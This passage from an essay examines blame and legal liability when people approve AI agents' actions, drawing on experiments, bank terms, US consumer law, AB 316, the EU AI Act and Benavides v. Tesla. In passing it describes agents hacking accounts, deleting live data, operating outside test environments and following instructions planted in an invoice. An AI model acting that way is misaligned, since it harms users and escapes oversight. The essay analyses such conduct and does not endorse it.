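| The AI asked for money and the person chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

Whoever chose the hacking usually got more of the blame, but people also blamed a human more than an AI for the same act. The gap was about 20 points for choosing to hack, about 30 for ordering the hack, and about 40 for carrying out an order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is because people see the AI as less autonomous. A person can refuse a criminal order, so obeying suggests that they share the aim, whereas people may see an obedient AI as under someone else's control.

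None of these stories includes an approval step. The employee in the rental firm's case falls between the first two rows, because the employee set a harmless goal and then agreed to the means the agent picked. If Brown had clicked yes to "Hack into these accounts?", people would presumably have blamed him almost as much as if he had ordered the hack. If he had clicked yes to "Proceed with step 4?", his blame might have been close to 50. "Delete volume 7?" is harder to place, because it names the act but not the fact that makes it harmful.

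In the fourth experiment, the story also mentioned the AI's developer. In the version where Brown had only asked for money, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants who read this version gave Brown significantly lower ratings than those who had read the story without a developer, even though the new version also said that he left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. When Brown had ordered the hack, mentioning the developer lowered his ratings less. Participants blamed the developer about as much for skipping the tests as for running them, seeing the danger and releasing the system anyway. On the shared view, this difference should matter, because the first is negligence and the second is recklessness.

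How much blame the employee gets may therefore depend on who else is mentioned in the account of what happened. If a developer answers the rental firm's complaint with a log showing only the employee's name and the time of the click, that account omits the developer's own role.

In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28, even though he had done the same thing as before. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have left Brown's score unchanged. Apparently many people use something like the pie model that Blomberg rejects, and assign Brown less blame when more parties share it.

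### A person who has to approve

*In the loop, out of sync*, a study for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, comes closer to testing approval. In its first experiment, 260 people read about a hospital's AI system that misclassifies a patient, who dies as a result. In one version, a nurse must authorise the system's decisions. In another, the nurse only monitors the system and can step in, and in a third, the nurse has no part in the decision. Participants then rated the responsibility of the nurse, the AI, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it.

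Participants rated the nurse who had to approve and the nurse who only monitored very similarly. Removing the nurse from the decision altogether made a very large difference to the nurse's ratings (more than 1.39 standard deviations). Ratings of the AI were effectively the same in all three versions. The similar ratings of the two nurses count against the argument that approvers are more responsible than supervisors because they act rather than merely fail to step in. But each participant read only one version, and people who saw the two nurses side by side might distinguish them.

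A second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the hospital had set up the system. In the good versions, the system met two requirements proposed by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It reliably responded to the considerations that the people in charge would think decisive, and at least one person understood what it could do, where it would fail and what effects it was likely to have. When the system failed these requirements, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they held the nurse equally responsible in both cases.

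Another experiment also suggests that people don't treat blame as having a fixed total. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked 2,765 Americans about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation, after which the driver kills a pedestrian. In some versions, an algorithm had recommended probation and the judge agreed. Participants blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less. If anything, they blamed the judge slightly more than one who had decided alone, though this small difference disappeared in a later sample. Some evidence suggested that agreeing with the algorithm made the judge seem to have given up their duty to use their own judgement, and that this increased the blame.

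Perhaps blame shrank for Brown but not for the nurse or the judge because their jobs require them to decide carefully whatever anyone else does, while a member of the public who asks a chatbot for money has no such duty. If so, observers will probably treat an employee whose job includes managing the firm's storage more like the nurse. If they learn that the prompt was badly designed, they will probably be angrier with the developer but no more forgiving of the employee.

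Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more when a machine has a manual mode, even if the human lacked the time or ability to use it. They also found signs that a manual mode reduces blame on the manufacturer, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control*. An approval step gives the user much more usable control than such a manual mode, so a developer may well gain from requiring approval, whether or not it prevents any harm.

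Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, told 250 people about a car that drives itself well for a long time and then suddenly asks the driver to take over. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. In different versions, the driver had been paying attention, had been using the entertainment system, or had let their mind wander to dinner or holidays. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash but did not blame them less for that reason. Overall, they put far more responsibility on the driver than on the car or its manufacturer. They also blamed drivers about equally whether their minds had wandered or they had chosen to read the news. The difference between drifting and choosing seemed important in the case of Rafaela Vasquez, and it seems important for an employee who has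 stopped taking in the prompts without deciding to.

People can also hold themselves more responsible when their teammate is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,801 participants considered a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story did not show which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. The effect was about as large when participants imagined themselves as that human member. They seemed to reason that the AI had less autonomy, so the human must have been the one really in control.

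Observers can still judge people more favourably for agreeing with an AI than for overruling it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people in the US and Germany to imagine judging a lawsuit over a chemotherapy dose that had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, the 1,202 Americans rated a doctor who accepted the advice at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness, and one who rejected it at 4.74. German doctors and laypeople also judged the doctor who accepted it more favourably. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, it made no meaningful difference whether the doctor accepted or rejected it. People may therefore forgive an approval more easily if the proposal looked like normal practice. Deleting unused storage is normal practice, so a prompt that describes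 volume 7 as "unused" could give the employee some protection from blame as well as a partial excuse.

No published experiment seems to vary what the approver knew. A simple experiment could describe the same deletion to four groups. In the first version, the agent never asks for approval. In the second, it asks to delete a volume identified only by number. In the third, it wrongly says the volume is unused, and in the fourth, it shows that the volume holds tomorrow's bookings. If observers blamed all three approvers equally, they would be basing blame on the click itself. If they blamed the last approver far more, ordinary opinion would support the view that only informed approval counts. The hospital study can't settle this because its second experiment varied the system's quality, not what the nurse saw.

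### Users who hide behind the machine

Developers may shift their responsibility onto users, but users can also try to shift theirs onto the AI agent.

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), used a dictator game, in which one person divides $10 between themselves and a stranger who has no say. Participants could have ChatGPT complete the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of participants chose it, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did.

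Generous people, who would normally have given more and felt worse about keeping the money, were more likely than selfish people to involve ChatGPT, so selfishness does not seem to explain the choice. People who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. For comparison, some participants followed the same procedure with an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that the AI gives people an easy way to unload responsibility because they see it as able to bear some.

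This fits the definition of laundering well. The participant controls the money, puts something else between themselves and the stranger, and credits it with a moral standing it may not have. The main difference is that the participant needs to convince themselves rather than someone else.

Observers may also blame people less for a bad result if they delegated to a machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment at a German university in which participants could rely on their own work in a logic task or delegate to a machine or another participant. When the result was bad, those who had delegated to a machine escaped blame, but those who had delegated to a person did not. Avoiding blame was probably not their main motive, since similar proportions delegated to the machine (41 of 73) and to the person (35 of 76).

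These delegators had handed over the whole task. The loan officer in the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues was still part of the team, and participants assigned extra responsibility to the officer. An approver can also still influence the outcome, so an approval step may reduce the protection from blame that full delegation provides.

The wording of an instruction affects how easily people can deny asking an AI to be dishonest. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments in which about 25% of people cheated when they had to give an AI specific rules, but over 85% did when they could set it a vague goal such as maximising profit. With a vague goal, they could benefit from the dishonesty without asking for it. A good approval prompt would make this much harder. Someone who tells an agent to minimise their tax bill can ignore how it does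 so, but not if the agent stops and asks, "Leave £4,000 of rental income off the return?" A prompt that says only "Submit return?" lets both the user and the developer avoid addressing the missing income.

Many users want an agent to ask before it acts, and most aren't trying to avoid blame. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students tried an agent on five tasks. They generally rated its work as successful, yet all 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part. One had told the agent to send an email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the email first. If Arnestad and colleagues are right, the final say that students like this one want will bring them more blame when something goes wrong.

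Users may not expect to be blamed for what an AI agent does. Forkast reports a survey linked to Riskified, a company that sells fraud protection to online shops, about AI agents that make unauthorised or mistaken purchases. About 51% of consumers held the AI platform responsible, and only 19% would accept responsibility themselves. Riskified stands to gain from worries about such purchases, and the question combines purchases that nobody authorised with mistakes that a user might have approved. Still, the answers differ sharply from the self-blame that people reported when they imagined working beside an AI at a bank.

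### How much ordinary judgements should count

Ordinary judgements deserve to be taken seriously partly because theories of responsibility depend on them. The lockpicking example persuades people because most of them already think the burglar is worse than the teacher. Blomberg's argument relies on the common verdict on Deception, even though he rejects the one on Testimony. The ratings help to show why it would be hard to believe a theory that blamed Brown no more for ordering the hack than for asking for money.

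Ordinary judgements also matter in practice. Hart and Honoré thought that legal causation follows distinctions people already make, and Carro and Lagnado present their work as evidence about those distinctions. *In the loop, out of sync* also argues from legitimacy that ordinary people are less likely to accept or comply with rules that assign responsibility in ways that seem arbitrary to them. This is a reason to explain an unpopular rule, and occasionally to change it, but it doesn't show that the popular judgement is correct.

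Some of these judgements are unreliable because they depend on things that can't affect responsibility. Describing the AI as two components cut Brown's blame by almost half, but users aren't less blameworthy because their software has more parts. People also blame drivers more when the car has a manual mode, even if the drivers have no time to use it and so gain no control from it. The judgements in the study by Beckers and colleagues are even harder to defend, because participants noticed that the driver was less able to prevent the crash but gave that no weight.

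People's judgments of blame also vary with their role. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for a study of AI in surgery, summarises surveys in which the public mostly held doctors responsible for harm from AI-assisted care, while doctors more often pointed to developers and institutions. Each group may know something the other doesn't, but each also has an interest in the answer. The employee can't appeal to common opinion if it changes with who is asked. People's feelings of responsibility also differ from observers' judgments. Faas and colleagues found that people with only one available action felt less responsible, whereas observers blame people for options they couldn't use.

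A judgement reasonably carries more weight if people would stand by it after learning what had influenced it. Most people would probably stand by blaming Brown more for ordering the hack than for making a vague request. They would probably be embarrassed to learn that they had blamed him less because the AI came in two parts. Blame for the employee passes this test if observers blame the employee because he or she knew, or could easily have found out, that volume 7 held live bookings. Their judgement looks much weaker if they would be just as harsh on someone whose screen had said that the volume was empty.

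## How contracts and law treat approved actions

Observers can blame several people for the same loss without deciding who pays for it, but when an AI agent sends money to the wrong place, a bank has to decide. In autumn 2026, several large American banks responded to this problem either by blocking agents or by treating the customer as having approved whatever an agent did.

### The banks' terms

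In November, Citi (2026) added a section on AI agents to its agreement for online banking. Citi cautions customers against giving an outside agent access to their accounts. If a customer does so, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You", even if the agent ignored its instructions, and accepts no duty to investigate. The customer is also responsible for actions beyond the authority they gave the agent, unless the law provides otherwise, and for anything strangers do with the login if it leaks.

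If a customer tells an agent to pay a $90 electricity bill and it pays $900, Citi will proceed as if the customer had wanted to pay the extra $810, though it doesn't claim that they did. This rule determines who bears the $810, but it gives no reason to think the customer deserves blame. It covers only outside agents, so it wouldn't apply if one of Citi's own AI tools made the same mistake.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises similar terms, in force since 24 November. Requests that come through a customer's AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The May version of the bank's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already said that customers who let another person use an account authorised everything that person did, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. But the bank also let customers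 give some people permission to view an account without moving money, a limit that does not apply to an agent that logs in with the customer's own password.

Customers accept Wells Fargo's new terms by continuing to bank online, so they can become responsible under them for an agent's requests through an approval they may not know they gave.

Other banks preferred to keep agents out. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it has worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. The bank also believes a human should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready, citing the risk of thousands of "rogue agents". Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in either, so its November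 terms seem to be meant for customers who let one in anyway.

Bank of America's approach gives customers more control than Citi's terms do, because customers who have to approve each payment can stop a wrong one. But an approval can require very little judgement. Before making an online transfer, Citi may phone the customer or ask for a code. Under its agreement, this step is meant to check that the request is authorised, not to detect errors in it. Someone who types in the code may have thought no harder about the payment than the employee did about volume 7.

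The banks cite customer safety and unsettled liability, but they also have money at stake. Albu reports that the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average American checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. An agent that must ask before every transfer would probably move much less of this cash, so the banks benefit from requiring human approval even when users catch no mistakes. This doesn't make the safety concerns a pretext, and regulators privately welcomed the restrictions.

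Regulators may be less happy with the terms on liability. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators are examining whether banks' policies on agentic AI are unfair.

### Handing over access

For personal accounts, a bank's contract can't entirely decide who bears the loss from a disputed transfer. A US rule called Regulation E limits how much a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) explain that a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the retail banks' trade body, a customer loses at most $50 if they report the transfer within two days of discovering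 it, and at most $500 if they report it later but within 60 days. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, so a customer who writes a PIN on the card has the same protection as one who memorises it. Many people would partly blame the first customer for a theft, but the bank still has to bear most of the loss.

However, customers lose this protection if they gave the other person access. Suppose you give a flatmate your card and PIN to withdraw $40 for groceries, and he takes $400 and keeps it. He had actual authority to withdraw only $40. But under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official interpretation of the rule, you are "fully liable" for what he took unless you had already told the bank that he was no longer authorised.

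This seems harsh, but the bank saw only a valid card and a correct PIN, and knew nothing about the groceries. A bank may likewise see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The customer at least chose the agent and knows what they asked it to do.

The law hasn't settled whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer has given access to. The exception applies to access given to a "person", which means a natural person or an organisation, according to the text of the regulation on Lexaris, a legal database. A program is neither, but the customer may still bear the loss. If the company running the agent counts as the person who received the login, the exception applies. If the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, the customer arguably started the transfer, so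 it wasn't unauthorised. To be protected, the customer would have to argue that the company started the transfer but never received access from them, and it is hard to argue both. The Consumer Bankers Association treats the question as open. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers think agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

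The rule on theft is clearer. If a customer shares their login with a company and a hacker steals it from that company's system, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau counts the hacker's transfers as unauthorised. The law also forbids agreements that waive this protection, so Citi's term on leaked logins looks hard to enforce against a personal customer in such a case. The outcome is less clear if a scammer plants instructions for the agent to read, as in the earlier example of the supplier's invoice, because the scammer never gets the login and the agent makes the payment using access the customer gave it.

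One grant of access can therefore have the same financial effect as approving every later payment, until the customer tells the bank to stop. But the customer hasn't decided to make each of those payments. Regulation E does recognise advance approval for transfers that recur at substantially regular intervals, such as a monthly bill. An agent that buys flights whenever the price looks good doesn't fit that description, because the customer doesn't know when or whom it will pay.

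None of this would protect the rental firm, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If the firm's agent had paid a false invoice instead of deleting volume 7, who bore the loss would depend largely on the firm's contract with its bank. Under Citi's agreement, for example, business customers accept responsibility if employees or third parties use their login to gain unauthorised access.

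### Permission to spend and permission to judge

Critics object that payment rules cover whether the agent had permission to pay but not whether it chose well. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that authorizing an agent to spend money does not authorize it to exercise judgment.

Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and founder of Integria AI, imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. A card dispute might recover some of the money, but existing rules don't clearly establish who should bear a loss caused by an agent's poor judgement.

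The user may still be bound by the bookings even though no person approved them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", as the Consumer Bankers Association notes.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, asks the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that always asks is just "a faster checkout button". While it lasts, how well it protects the user depends largely on what the prompt shows. If the flights are for the wrong weekend, the user couldn't tell from a prompt showing only the airline and the price, but would have a fair chance of noticing if it also showed the dates and the word "non-refundable".

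Better records would help only up to a point. Google's protocol for agent payments uses signed mandates to record what a user asked for and approved. Wagman points out that a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in their interest. Wagman wants mandates to state the user's priorities and when the agent must ask again, and wants agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty.

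Wagman also wants the industry to decide in advance who bears each kind of loss, perhaps by choosing whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chips, by making whoever hadn't adopted them pay for certain counterfeit fraud. For volume 7, the developer could probably have prevented the harm most cheaply, by making the prompt show when a program last used the volume. For a holiday request that says only "somewhere warm", the user might be the one who could do so.

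The Consumer Bankers Association also suggests that the industry consider private rules covering banks, merchants and developers. Wagman doubts that private standards will settle liability, because everyone writing them would want someone else to bear the loss. Customers would have little influence over such rules. The Association says that consumers rarely read their contracts with providers and have little bargaining power.

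### Blaming the agent

A company may say that an agent acted on its own, rather than that the user approved the action. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, rejected that excuse on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him as saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", we wouldn't ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson also criticised companies for trying to avoid liability by describing agents as if they were people.

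PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) presents this as a warning to businesses that use agents, which would include the rental firm. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC is also investigating the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR, partly over incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

The comparison with a tool is less helpful when a developer's customer approved the action. Taken literally, it suggests that the employee, who told the tool to delete volume 7, is responsible along with the firm. Two years earlier, Ferguson had objected to penalising the company behind the writing tool Rytr for fake reviews that other people could write with it. But the employee didn't misuse the agent. If the developer's prompt described a live volume as unused, the developer was partly at fault.

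Ferguson also said that audit trails show what really happened. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits the company enforced. Those logs would not record what the approver saw.

California has turned part of Ferguson's position into law. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. So a developer sued over the lost bookings couldn't argue that the agent chose volume 7 by itself, but could argue that the employee approved the deletion. The court could then consider the quality of the approval prompt as well as the employee's click.

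Approval might matter most where the law requires intent. The main US hacking law applies only to people who access a computer intentionally, which is hard to prove if an agent breaks in without being told to. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for without anybody being liable. A user may supply the missing intent by clicking yes to "Log in to this company's server with the password I found?", but probably not by clicking yes to "Continue?"

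Members of Congress have proposed ways to close this gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Under a rule like that, a developer could be liable even if it had built a good approval step.

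### Article 14 and human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. European legislators have therefore accepted that a person may agree with a system without judging what it proposes.

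The Act requires something very like an approval step for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions, including some for police and border control.

Article 14's weak point is its emphasis on making overseers aware of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias, so awareness is unlikely to be enough. But Article 14 also makes the design the provider's duty. A provider whose approval prompts are so poor that nobody can judge them can't treat the resulting approvals as proof of effective oversight.

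Article 14 wouldn't normally help with volume 7, because it covers systems for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not an ordinary agent that tidies cloud storage. It also doesn't decide who pays compensation. Its duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

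### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case shows how a court can divide a loss between a company and the person who was supposed to supervise its system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was standing with her beside the SUV.

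Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's adaptive cruise control. McGee said he had trusted the car to brake if something was in the way. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had made it sound more capable than it was.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had settled separately and wasn't a defendant. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own percentage of fault, so Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $242.6 million. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

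The 67% the jury assigned to McGee reduced the compensation Tesla had to pay, but it didn't reduce the punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant's own conduct. That fits the view that one person's fault doesn't reduce another's, although a jury's award doesn't prove that view.

If a court divided the rental customers' €9,000 loss in the same proportions, the developer would owe €2,970 and the firm would owe €6,030 for its employee's share. But these percentages wouldn't automatically apply, because McGee was supervising a car and took his eyes off the road, whereas the employee answered a question that the developer had written. An employee who ignored a clear warning might deserve a larger share than McGee, and one who read a false description might deserve a much smaller share.

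### How much an approval counts

The rules give approval very different weight.

| Rule | What an approval does | What it means for laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Citi's and Wells Fargo's terms | Decisive: giving an agent access can count as authorising what it does | The bank can cite an authorisation that the customer never gave for that payment |
| Regulation E | Decisive if the customer handed over access, until they withdraw it | A bank can't use a contract to extend this to stolen logins |
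| Ferguson's remarks | Irrelevant to whether a company can blame its agent | The company can't hide behind the agent |
| AB 316 | One factor, as evidence of causation or someone else's fault | A company can't blame the agent's autonomy but can still point to the user |
| Article 14 | Not enough unless the person can oversee the system effectively | A weak approval step may itself break the rules |
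| *Benavides* | One factor: the jury weighed the driver's poor supervision | The driver's fault reduces the company's share without removing it |

The banks' terms come closest to laundering, since the banks benefit from them and know that customers can't control everything an agent does. But a bank that openly warns its customers, and then makes a payment requested with the correct login, isn't necessarily hiding anything. It would be hiding something if it noticed ten transfers to a new payee at three in the morning, let them through, and told the customer only that the customer had authorised them. The customer may have agreed to bear that loss, but the bank would still have to explain why it ignored the warning signs.

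Ferguson's position and AB 316 could also have the side effect of giving companies more reason to blame their users, since they couldn't blame their agents. An approval log makes blaming users easier, but this defence may work only in part. The Miami jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.
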